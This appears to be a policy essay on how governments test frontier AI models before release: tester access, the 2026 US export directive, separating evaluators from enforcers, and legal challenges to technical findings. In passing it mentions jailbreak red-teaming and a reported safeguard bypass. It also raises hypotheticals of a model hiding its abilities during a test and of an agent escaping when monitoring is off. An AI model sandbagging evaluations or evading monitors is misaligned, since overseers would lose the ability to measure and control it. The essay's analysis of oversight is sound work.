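Companies publish little about how much time and information they give outside testers. Before it launched Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had the US government, AISI, several private organisations and its own staff attack the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that they spent thousands of hours in total over several weeks and that nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works very broadly against the safeguards. This was a serious effort, but the total combines the hours of employees and outsiders. AISI's failure to find a universal jailbreak would be fairly reassuring if it had spent 2,000 hours trying, but would prove little if it had spent 50.

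Access to the models varied between launches. AISI tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted its release to selected American organisations, according to eWeek. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' report that comparable American organisations did get access, and that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI before launch. At about the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

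| Model | Tester | Access obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | US government, AISI and private organisations | Tests of safeguards in the weeks before launch |
| Mythos 5 | AISI | Tested despite the limited US release |
| Mythos 5 | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | From September, after months of talks |
| Mythos 5.1 | AISI | None before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Tested before public release |
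| GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | Version with cyber safeguards disabled |

The American government is in the best position to run such tests. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the government had agreed tests with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The executive order signed the next month envisaged developers voluntarily sharing new models with the government 30 days before a wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. A month allows useful testing, but is probably too short for tests with the largest budgets and many thousands of repetitions.

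Private evaluators have the least certain access. Hurel and colleagues described decisions about this access as ad hoc and found no international standard for it. The EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access a company has given them. These researchers cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or a separate filter, so they may report on the wrong one.

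### The export directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company said it could comply only by switching off both models for all customers.

The government cited national security, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic has a product to defend, but outsiders cannot check the government's side because officials have not published their evidence.

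The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. No public account describes what happened to AISI's access in the meantime, but the order as written applied to its British staff because they were foreign nationals. A foreign institute can lose access to a model because of a decision in Washington, even if it has an excellent relationship with the developer.

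The White House's request in September that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from AISI confirmed this, and it required no legal order. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a senior official told Politico the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That is a reasonable aim, given that American companies build most of the leading models. When AISI's access returned in October, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

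Observers drew opposite conclusions from the loss of Mythos 5.1. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory because an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

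McBride's point also weakens Newton-Rex's remedy, because legal compulsion helps a foreign tester against a reluctant company but much less against the company's own government. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but it could not cancel an American export order. If the European Commission had been able to demand access to Mythos 5 in mid-June, Anthropic would have had to disobey either the Commission or the US government. The Commission could have fined the company or kept the model off the European market, but it still could not have tested the model.

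### Evidence that would settle the point

Cooperation probably works better than legal compulsion for measuring a model's abilities. The developer has to prepare a version without safeguards, provide enough computing power and explain which tools suit the model, and an unwilling company can do each of these badly without clearly breaking the law. RUSI reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator. It names no company and gives no example, but the explanation is plausible.

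Compulsion is likely to work better for documents, because the most important ones may embarrass the company. A developer has no obvious reason to volunteer an email in which a manager ignored a warning. Bank supervision offers an approach between compulsion and voluntary disclosure. Resident supervisors have a standing right to information, which makes most formal demands unnecessary. Governments have not tried this with AI developers.

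These judgements rest more on reasoning about incentives than on results. A direct comparison would test the same version of a model twice, once with the company's consent and once under a legal demand. AISI and the AI Office could agree in advance on the tasks, the token budget and the number of attempts. They could then record how many days each waited for access, which versions and logs each received, and how often the company's engineers helped. If the AI Office got a weaker version or found fewer dangerous abilities, the case for cooperation would be much stronger. Finding a danger in internal records that the company had not shown AISI would instead greatly strengthen the case for compulsion.

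One comparison would not be enough, because a company that knew about the experiment might treat both testers equally well to avoid looking obstructive. AISI's access might also be good partly because developers hope to discourage Parliament from passing a law. If Britain gave AISI a legal right to obtain models, researchers could run a useful second test by comparing what developers gave the institute before and after the law took effect.

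The AI Office may already have some of the evidence about documents. It holds both what OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the attacks of summer 2026 and their replies to its later formal demands. If the Commission published a summary of what the formal replies added, with business secrets removed, outsiders could see how much the companies had left out of their voluntary disclosures.

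## Whether separation protects experts' independence

Testers with excellent access may still have reasons to soften or exaggerate their results. Separating them from the enforcer could remove some of those reasons, but critics reply that a small separate body is easy to underfund or ignore.

### Companies, politicians and enforcers

Companies can influence experts through jobs, fees and access to the next model. Politicians appoint the people in charge, set budgets and sometimes decide what experts may publish. Enforcers want their cases to succeed, and an expert who works beside them every day may start to interpret ambiguous results in their favor.

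Separation should reduce the pressure from enforcers, and there is good experimental evidence that this pressure is real. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid about 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files. Some believed the prosecution had hired them, and others believed the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous, and the gap was wider on the test that left more to personal judgement. This kind of bias has much more room to affect a decision about whether a model was trying to deceive its users than a count of how often it broke into a network.

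The effect on the other two pressures depends on the details.

| Pressure from | How separation could help | How separation could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Testers have no settlement to negotiate with the company | Testers without legal powers need the company's consent |
| Politicians | A law can give the body fixed terms and its own budget | Without such a law, ministers can cut the body without stopping any cases |
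| Enforcers | Nobody in charge of the testers needs to win a case | The enforcer may disregard the experts or hire its own |

### Accident investigators

The United States has kept its accident investigators separate from its transport regulators for half a century. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. In 1974 Congress made the Board independent of the department and authorised it to evaluate government safety agencies, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose mistakes can contribute to a crash, so investigators who stayed there would sometimes have had to blame their own colleagues.

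The NTSB cannot regulate or start enforcement action, although it hears appeals from pilots and mariners against penalties. The U.S. Code also bars the use of the Board's accident reports in civil suits for damages. Federal rules limit testimony by the Board's staff, partly to preserve its impartiality (Code of Federal Regulations (2011)). If a report could decide how much an airline owed the victims' families, lawyers would contest its wording. Litigants can still use the investigators' factual reports. A similar law for AI could keep a testing institute's opinions out of court while letting victims rely on its logs and measurements.

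Most recipients do what the Board recommends. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) cites an earlier review of nearly 9,000 recommendations issued between 1967 and 1995, which found that recipients had accepted and implemented over 80%. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that the Board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable in 2025. These figures are somewhat flattering because the Board itself decides what counts as acceptable, a former NTSB executive wrote the earlier review, and the 2025 count leaves out recommendations that are still open, often after several years. Even so, the record is impressive for a body that cannot enforce its recommendations.

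Its worst recent failure concerns the January 2025 collision near Washington between an airliner and an Army helicopter, which killed 67 people. The Board blamed systemic failures at the FAA, which had let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards and had not acted on recommendations to move them. The Board issued 50 new recommendations in January 2026. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that by September the Board had judged the FAA's answers to 11 of 33 recommendations unacceptable.

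The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, a system that shows pilots the aircraft around them. The Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the system could have warned the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA had made some changes, including an order to keep planes and helicopters apart. The House and the Senate had each passed a safety bill but had not agreed on one. Homendy (2026) wrote in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that "we are no closer today" to closing many of the serious gaps.

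Separation protected the investigators' judgement in this case, because an investigator employed by the FAA would have found it very hard to publish the same conclusion. But separation could not make the FAA act. US law partly remedies this by requiring the Secretary of Transportation to answer the Board's recommendations in writing within 90 days, so a refusal at least becomes public. AI developers have no such duty to answer AISI.

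### Food scientists and glyphosate

The European Union separated science from decisions on food after the BSE ("mad cow") crisis of the 1990s. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), founded in 2002, assesses risks, and the European Commission and member states decide what to allow. The weedkiller glyphosate severely strained this division.

In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The cancer agency had used publicly available studies, including some on commercial weedkillers, while EFSA had concentrated on glyphosate itself and also used manufacturers' unpublished studies. Member states argued for two years and then renewed glyphosate's EU approval for five years, although the European Commission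 had first proposed fifteen. In 2023 EFSA found no critical areas of concern but listed gaps in the data. Member states did not reach the necessary majority for or against renewal, so the Commission renewed the approval for ten years.

Governments could therefore give weight to public distrust in 2017 without asking the scientists to change their conclusion, which is how the division should work. The division did much less to limit companies' influence on the evidence. EU law requires the manufacturer to supply most of the safety studies. A report commissioned by members of the European Parliament found in 2019 that the German authorities who prepared the first assessment for EFSA had copied long passages from the manufacturers' application. The German institute responsible replied that copying was normal where it agreed with the text.

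The EU's remedy, in force since 2021, requires EFSA to publish the studies that companies submit. Companies must also register a study when they commission it, which makes an unfavourable one harder to hide. Regulators could apply the registration rule to frontier AI. A developer would have to tell the regulator about a planned test of dangerous abilities before running it, so the regulator would notice if the developer's safety report later left the test out.

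### France merges its nuclear experts into the regulator

France moved in the opposite direction. The Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) regulated reactors, while a separate institute, IRSN, examined the technical files and did research. On 1 January 2025 a law merged them into one authority, ASNR, which took over nearly all of IRSN's work (ASNR, 2026). The merger combined 1,600 people from IRSN with 500 from ASN, according to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale.

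The government wanted quicker and simpler oversight because France plans to build new reactors. A single authority could also direct research towards its decisions and give one account of the danger in an emergency. Opponents thought the merger would remove the main safeguard. The trade union CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN* argues that whoever makes the decision must not control the risk assessment that precedes it. The National Assembly rejected a first attempt at the merger in 2023, and Parliament passed the law in 2024.

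The law kept some separation inside the new authority, ASNR, whose internal rules must distinguish the people responsible for an expert assessment from those who draft the decision. ASNR presented these rules to OPECST, Parliament's science and technology office, before adopting them.

Most of the evidence since then comes from ASNR. Its board declared in March 2026 that the authority was fully operational (ASNR). In June it issued a joint statement with two transparency bodies praising the French model of independence (ASNR, HCTISN and ANCCLI's *20 ans de la loi relative à la transparence* (2026)). Research has continued, and World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026) describes a new site for studying safety systems in innovative reactors. ASNR also still seeks outside advice, and in October it looked for an independent firm to review the environmental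 study for two reactors that state-owned EDF plans at Gravelines, according to La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026).

None of this shows whether ASNR's experts feel free to contradict the colleagues who draft its decisions, and no independent evaluation of that question is publicly known. Before the merger, anyone could compare IRSN's published opinions with ASN's decisions and see where the regulator had not followed the advice. A researcher could count those disagreements, then count the disagreements between ASNR's published assessments and its decisions. A sharp fall would suggest either that the experts had become more cautious or that the two groups now settled their differences in private.

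### Politicians' hold over the enforcers

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, President Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner of the FTC, although he had given none of the reasons the law required. The majority held that the President must be able to remove officials who exercise his power, because voters hold him responsible for what they do. It added that officials free of the President often become more subservient to Congress. Slaughter had argued that Congress could reasonably decide that some agencies need impartiality "free from the suspicion of partisan direction".

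The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* left the FTC with two of its five commissioners, both from the President's party, according to the National Law Review. If the agency's technologists reach an unwelcome conclusion about a company, the President can now dismiss the commissioners who act on it. The Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from removal on the same day, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*.

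The Court did not decide whether its ruling applies to bodies that only investigate. It cited an older case that had contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress may therefore be able to protect the head of a testing institute from dismissal even though it cannot protect an FTC commissioner. That would give separation a legal advantage in the United States, but CAISI does not currently have this protection because it is part of the Commerce Department.

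The NTSB may show whether the advantage exists. The White House dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 and another member, Todd Inman, in March 2026. The law allows removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", according to *Blocking the Unlawful Removal of the Former Vice Chair*, a page by Brown's lawyers at Democracy Forward. The White House accused Inman of drinking on the job and harassing staff, which he denies (Funk 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*). Brown is suing, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump* lists the case as ongoing. The Board also handles appeals against penalties, which could weaken his argument because a court might regard that work as executive. Brown's dismissal did not stop the Board from publishing severe findings about the FAA eight months later.

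In January 2025, British ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, without any court case. The interim chair, Doug Gurr, was a former head of Amazon's UK business, and the CMA's fake-reviews case against Amazon was still open. The CMA continued to act against large companies, obtaining undertakings from Amazon and designating Google and Apple. Cases that its staff decided not to propose are much harder to identify.

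The European Commission faces pressure from the Trump administration, which regards the Digital Services Act as censorship and has threatened tariffs over Europe's digital rules. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. They were Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the law, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so the same commissioners may have to weigh fining a company against the risk of tariffs.

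The Commission has not openly given in to US pressure. Its extension of the case against X in January is better evidence of this than its 2026 findings against TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese. An independent agency of the kind Bruegel proposes would at least take enforcement decisions away from people who also negotiate tariffs. But it would not protect anyone from a visa ban, which can be imposed on a scientist in a separate institute as easily as on an official.

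### Auditors whom the platforms pay

The Digital Services Act also relies on private experts. Under Article 37, very large platforms must pay an outside firm to audit their compliance every year. The firm must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. But the platform chooses the auditor. Large accounting firms carried out several of the first audits, which were published in late 2024. Some auditors declined to assess compliance with duties that the Commission was already investigating, even though an independent opinion would have been most useful there.

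Strong evidence from another field suggests that this way of paying auditors distorts their findings. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant hired its own pollution auditor. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

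Auditing a recommender system involves more judgement than measuring smoke, as Gujarat's auditors did, so an auditor's bias is probably harder to detect. The Commission could copy the remedy fairly cheaply. It already charges platforms a fee for their supervision, and with a change in the law it could assign the auditors itself and pay them from a similar fee. The same arrangement would suit the private firms that evaluate frontier models. Most of these firms depend on developers for access, even when they take no money from them.

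### Jobs and declared interests

No one appears to have systematically studied how staff move between AI developers and government testers, but individual moves are easy to find. AISI has recruited from the developers, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of its American counterpart, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. None of these moves is evidence that a test was biased.

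Research on US patent examiners gives a better idea of the risk, because they too are technical experts who judge companies that might employ them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that these patents tended to be of lower quality. AI testers may also have an incentive to be strict, since finding a serious flaw shows potential employers their skill. Separating testers from the enforcer makes little difference to these incentives, because a developer can hire from an institute as easily as from a regulator. Governments could begin by publishing how many testers join from and leave for each developer every year.

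The EU has stricter rules for the AI Act's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office. Members must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family, and update the declaration when something changes. The European Commission publishes these declarations with the members' biographies.

The ban on working for AI companies covers only a member's term of office (European Commission). The panel includes Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which has tested developers' models before release. There is no sign that their backgrounds have influenced the panel, and excluding everyone with such experience would rule out many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

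The panel also depends on the enforcer, though this gets less attention. The Commission decides whether to renew members' two-year terms. The AI Office helps run the secretariat that manages conflicts of interest, and it can dismiss a member who breaks the independence rules. The panel has so far directed its hard questions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which suits the AI Office. A formal alert about a danger the office had chosen not to pursue would better test the panel's independence.

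### Starved or ignored

These cases offer little evidence that separate bodies are easier to deprive of resources. The NTSB's staff fell from 445 in the 2024 financial year to 416 in September 2025, a loss of about 7%. The FTC, which has enforcement powers, probably lost close to a fifth of its staff. IRSN was absorbed by a regulator despite having three times as many staff. Politicians' intentions and a body's legal protection seem to matter more than whether it can impose fines.

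The claim that separate bodies are easier to ignore is much stronger, as the FAA's answers after the Washington collision show. A legal duty to reply in public would help without making the experts enforcers.

Separation protects experts from an enforcer that wants to win its cases, but Britain has no enforcer for frontier AI. Separation therefore does little to protect AISI at present, and companies and ministers can still put pressure on it. A statute giving its head a fixed term and the institute a right to publish would do more for its independence today than greater distance from a regulator. That distance would become valuable if Parliament created an enforcer for frontier AI.

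An experiment like the one with forensic psychologists could measure how much evaluators' employers affect their judgement. Researchers could give the same logs of AI agents' behaviour to evaluators at AISI, the AI Office and private audit firms, and ask how serious each incident was. Some logs should come from models trained to misbehave, so that the researchers know the right answer. They would tell half of each group that the developer had commissioned the work and the other half that an enforcer had. If the AI Office's staff saw misconduct in harmless logs more often than AISI's did, the case for separation would be much stronger. If private auditors missed the planted misconduct only when they thought the developer was paying, governments should give more weight to who pays testers and less to which organisation they work in.

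## Whether findings survive legal challenge in time

A technical finding can be sound enough to publish but too weak to support a fine. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 70% chance that a new model hid its abilities during a test. The evaluator should tell a minister at once, but a judge could hardly uphold a fine on that evidence. Gathering stronger evidence might take a year, and by then the developer would have replaced the model. Defenders of research institutes therefore argue that enforcement comes too late for frontier AI. Defenders of enforcement bodies reply that companies can ignore a quick report, and that officials work more carefully when they expect a company's lawyers to attack their evidence.

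The same tests can meet one standard of proof but not another. Neven (2007), in *Introduction*, wrote as the European Commission's chief competition economist that contradictory studies do not simply cancel each other out. A claim is more likely than not to be true if most sound studies support it and the exceptions are no better, but it is not settled beyond reasonable doubt if equally good studies disagree.

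Research institutes mostly avoid legal challenges to their findings, because courts generally review only acts that change someone's legal position. For example, OpenAI could not ask a judge to annul AISI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How closely judges look

Companies can challenge European Commission decisions in the General Court and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The leading case on technical evidence is *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), about a blocked merger between two packaging companies. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion in economic matters but held that judges must still examine how the Commission interpreted the evidence. The European Commission's *Proceedings for the application of Articles 101 and 102 TFEU* (2021) applies the same standard to technical data. Judges ask whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent,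 whether it includes all the relevant data, and whether it can support the conclusion. An AI evaluation could fail this test if it left out unsuccessful runs, or if it tested only one version of a model and drew conclusions about three others.

When the Commission imposes a fine, any doubt in the judges' minds benefits the company. The General Court of the European Union (2022) explained in a competition case that if the Commission argues that only illegal behaviour can explain the facts, the company wins by offering another plausible explanation. But the company has to show why the Commission's evidence is unreliable if that evidence would normally prove the breach. If officials inferred from an agent's escape that a developer had neglected its monitoring, the developer could answer that a supplier had misconfigured a router. An internal email in which a manager ordered staff to switch the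 monitoring off would be much harder to answer. Courts have not yet reviewed a fine under the AI Act, but they would probably apply similar rules.

In the United States, a judge may exclude a technical finding before the trial begins. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to exclude unreliable scientific evidence. They may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether specialists generally accept it. Since December 2023, the federal rule on expert testimony has stated explicitly that the side calling an expert must show that the evidence more likely than not meets the standard. AISI's Zero Energy test would do fairly well on documentation but would be weakest on error rate, because nobody knows how often success on a simulated network predicts success against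 a real company.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year practice of judges accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, but they still defer considerably to an agency's findings of fact. If Congress gave an agency power over models that pose an "unreasonable risk", a court would decide what those words covered, but it would probably accept a well-documented test result. The ruling therefore threatens an agency's authority to act on a finding more than the finding itself.

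British courts give the CMA more freedom over the largest technology companies than in ordinary competition cases. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition Appeal Tribunal mostly reviews whether the CMA acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, rather than deciding afresh whether it was right. Companies can still appeal against fines on their merits.

Even this lighter review can catch serious mistakes. The Tribunal applied the same approach in June 2022 when Meta challenged the order to sell Giphy. It rejected Meta's objections to the CMA's analysis but found that the CMA had withheld competitor information that Meta needed for its defence. The CMA reconsidered the case and ordered the sale again in October, so withholding the information delayed the order by four months.

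### Why the Commission hired a chief economist

EU competition law offers the closest precedent for AI, because the Commission changed where its experts worked after judges rejected their analysis. Within five months in 2002, the Court of First Instance annulled three Commission decisions to block mergers. *The Changing Role of Economics in Competition Policy Decisions* (Evans and Grave, 2005) describes what went wrong in two of them. Evans had advised Microsoft in its own dispute with the Commission, but the paper relies largely on the published judgments.

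In one case, Airtours, a British holiday company, wanted to buy its rival First Choice. The merged company would have had 32% of the market for short-haul package holidays, and it and two other operators would together have had over 80%. The Commission feared that the three would limit the number of holidays they sold without an explicit agreement. For that to work, each would have to notice when another exceeded the limit. The judges found that the operators' plans were too complicated for rivals to monitor, and that smaller companies could together sell enough extra holidays to defeat the scheme. The Commission had also described demand as almost flat in one passage and growing in another, and had ignored available figures on recent growth.

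In the Tetra Laval case, the Commission feared that a company dominant in drinks cartons would use that position to take over the market for plastic bottling machines. The judges accepted that this could happen, but found that the Commission had not proved the market growth on which its prediction depended. Evans and Grave conclude that officials had begun to treat theories about what could happen as evidence of what would happen. AI evaluators face the same temptation, since a regulator has to judge how a model will behave and most of their tests measure only its capabilities.

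The Commission created the post of chief competition economist in July 2003. In *The Origins of the Chief Economist Team*, Lowe (2018), who headed the competition department when the post was designed, maintains that pressure for better economics had begun well before the court defeats. The chief economist serves for three years, a limit meant to protect the post's independence. Members of the team can join an investigation, where the case manager sets their work, but the chief economist may disagree with the case team. According to Evans and Grave, the chief economist reports directly to the head of the department and can take concerns to the commissioner.

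At first, the team had ten economists in a department with roughly 500 people enforcing competition law, while the two American agencies together had well over 100 economists. Neven estimated in 2007 that about 150 professionals worked for the main private consultancies that companies could hire. By 2018, the team had grown to about 30.

The Commission also uses peer review panels in some cases. Officials from outside the case team read the whole file, question the investigators and debate the case. They can recommend more work, fewer charges or dropping the case. The head of the department chooses which cases get a panel, with the commissioner's agreement, so a weak case can escape review. Companies never learn who sat on the panel or what it recommended, and the chief economist's advice is normally confidential too.

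These reforms put some experts outside the case team but kept them in the same department. The experts can stop a bad case early, before the department has spent much on it, and investigators can speak frankly to them. But nobody outside the department can tell whether it overruled them, and they can slow a case down. Lowe remembers one director proposing a heavy fine before his team had all the facts, and a chief economist asking for six more months to study bidding data.

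### The Intel case

The Commission's case against Intel was a hard test of the reforms. In May 2009 the Commission fined the chip maker €1.06 billion for trying to exclude its competitor AMD between 2002 and 2007. Intel had given rebates to Dell, HP, NEC and Lenovo on condition that they bought all or nearly all of their processors from Intel, and had paid a retailer, Media-Saturn, to sell only computers with Intel chips. It had also paid computer makers to cancel or delay products containing AMD's chips, payments the Commission called "naked restrictions".

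To judge the rebates, the Commission used an "as-efficient-competitor" test. A computer maker that moved some orders to AMD would lose Intel's rebate on everything else it bought. The test works out how low a competitor's price would have to be to compensate the customer, and whether a company with Intel's costs could afford that price. In a simplified version, the price is

*e* = *P* − *r*/*c*

where *P* is Intel's price before the conditional rebate, *r* is the rebate per chip and *c* is the share of orders the customer could realistically move.

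Suppose the price of a chip is €100, the rebate is €10 and the cost of making the chip is €60. If the customer could move 20% of its orders to a competitor, the competitor would have to charge €50 and would lose money. If the customer could move 40%, the competitor could charge €75 and make a profit. The competitor breaks even at 25%, so the result depends heavily on an estimate of the share the customer could move, which the two sides are bound to dispute.

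The European University Institute counts 151 pages of economic analysis in the Commission's decision against Intel. But the Commission argued that it didn't need this analysis, because earlier judgments treated rebates like Intel's as illegal by their nature. The General Court agreed in 2014 and did not examine the economic test. In 2017 the Court of Justice sent the case back, ruling that the General Court had to consider Intel's criticisms of the test because the test had played an important part in the decision.

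*The General Court annuls in part the Commission decision imposing a fine* (General Court of the European Union, 2022) lists the faults the judges found in the decision.

| Customer | Fault in the Commission's analysis |
|---|---|
| Dell | Intel's evidence raised doubt about the share of orders Dell could have moved |
| HP | The analysis did not show an effect for the whole period |
| NEC | The Commission got the value of the rebates wrong and applied one quarter's result to several years without enough justification |
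| Lenovo | The Commission made errors in valuing benefits other than cash |
| Media-Saturn | The Commission applied the NEC result for one quarter to the whole period without explaining why |

The judges also found that the Commission had not properly considered how much of the market the rebates covered or how long they lasted. They left the finding about the naked restrictions in place but cancelled the entire fine, because they could not tell how much of it related to those restrictions.

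The Commission appealed and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court* (2024) reports that judges must examine any argument that could invalidate the test's conclusions, and that they need not uphold a decision using reasoning that the decision does not coherently set out.

Meanwhile the Commission had imposed a new fine of €376 million for the naked restrictions alone. In December 2025 the General Court upheld that decision but cut the fine to €237 million, less than a quarter of the Commission's first fine, partly because the payments had affected relatively few computers (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025)). LexBlog dates the investigation from 2004, while Macfarlanes' *Intel saga may finally be at an end* counts more than 25 years of proceedings, presumably from AMD's first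 complaint in 2000.

The chief economist's team had existed for almost six years when the Commission fined Intel, and two of its members, Neven and de la Mano, discussed the case in a review of their recent work. Internal experts therefore did not prevent the errors. The experts may have missed them, or they may have warned the case team and lost the argument. Their advice is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

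In fairness to the Commission, the Court of Justice clarified the law eight years after the decision, and officials who thought the economic test was optional had less reason to perfect it. But that doesn't excuse applying one quarter's result to five years, which a good reviewer should question whatever the law requires.

The simpler evidence against Intel held up better in court. To prove that Intel had paid companies to delay AMD products, investigators did not need to estimate what a hypothetical competitor could afford. The AI Office would similarly find it easier to defend a fine for concealing an incident than one that depended on how likely a model was to cause a catastrophe. It should also state how much of any fine relates to each breach, so that the rest can stand if a court rejects one finding.

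### A developer's rights under the AI Act

A regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 contains the rules for contesting a case under the AI Act. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

Article 7 gives a developer at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The answer can be up to 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. The developer can ask for more time if it gives good reasons before the deadline, and the Commission will consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late.

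The developer can see the file only after it receives the preliminary findings. Under Article 8 it gets every document mentioned in the findings, with other people's business secrets removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file without those redactions. The developer must name them in advance. They may not be its employees, and they may not tell it what the confidential documents contain. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, that person and the developer must both report it. The Commission can still withhold a document in exceptional cases, or provide an edited version to avoid excessive delay.

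Article 8 also excludes the internal documents of the Commission and of the AI Act's Scientific Panel, unless the Commission needs to disclose information to prove a breach. A developer might therefore never learn that several panel members doubted a test. The position is less clear when the Commission appoints a panel member to carry out an evaluation. The member's report would presumably count as evidence, but their earlier emails to the rest of the panel might not.

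Article 9 lets the Commission ask whoever supplied a document to identify the secrets in it and justify treating them as secret. The developer's representatives may also see a volunteered document under Article 8. A foreign testing institute might therefore hesitate to share a confidential report with the Commission.

Companies get more procedural support in competition cases than under the AI regulation. The European Commission's *Template pursuant to Section 3(a) of the ICN Framework on Competition Agency* (2026) describes meetings where officials update companies on their case. It also describes Hearing Officers from outside the competition department, who deal with complaints about procedure and organise oral hearings. The AI regulation provides for neither hearings nor an independent officer.

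### Could a developer properly contest an evaluation?

There is a good case that a developer could challenge the evaluators' findings effectively. It knows its model better than anyone and already has the computers to run it. Its outside experts can read the evaluators' full results and look for mistakes. The Commission's decision to impose a fine under the AI Act is also not final, because EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

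Three weeks is enough time for a developer to repeat a test many times. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so the developer could fit 32 runs of that length into 21 days even if it ran them one after another. It could run hundreds at once if it had the test itself.

The best counterargument is that the developer may not get access to the test. The engineers who understand the model cannot see confidential parts of the file, and the outside experts who can see them may never have worked with the model. To protect the test, the Commission may keep the questions from those engineers and have the developer switch off its logs, leaving only the evaluators' record of what happened. Few people have the skill to check such a record, and many of them work for AI companies.

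An earlier merger case suggests that judges would take this objection seriously. In 2013 the Commission blocked the parcel company UPS from buying its rival TNT, relying partly on a statistical model that it had changed late in the case without showing UPS the final version. The General Court annulled the decision for that reason in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2019, by which time FedEx owned TNT.

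The Commission could give a developer's outside experts the exact test program, the settings, the number of attempts and the complete logs, and let them repeat the test on a secure computer. The experts could ask the developer's engineers technical questions without revealing the test tasks. Neven describes a similar exchange in competition cases, where the Commission has procedures to give companies full access to the data and methods behind its economic analysis and expects the same from them. With that access, 21 days would probably be enough to check a single test, though not a large set of them, whereas even six months might not be enough without it.

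### From first concern to binding decision

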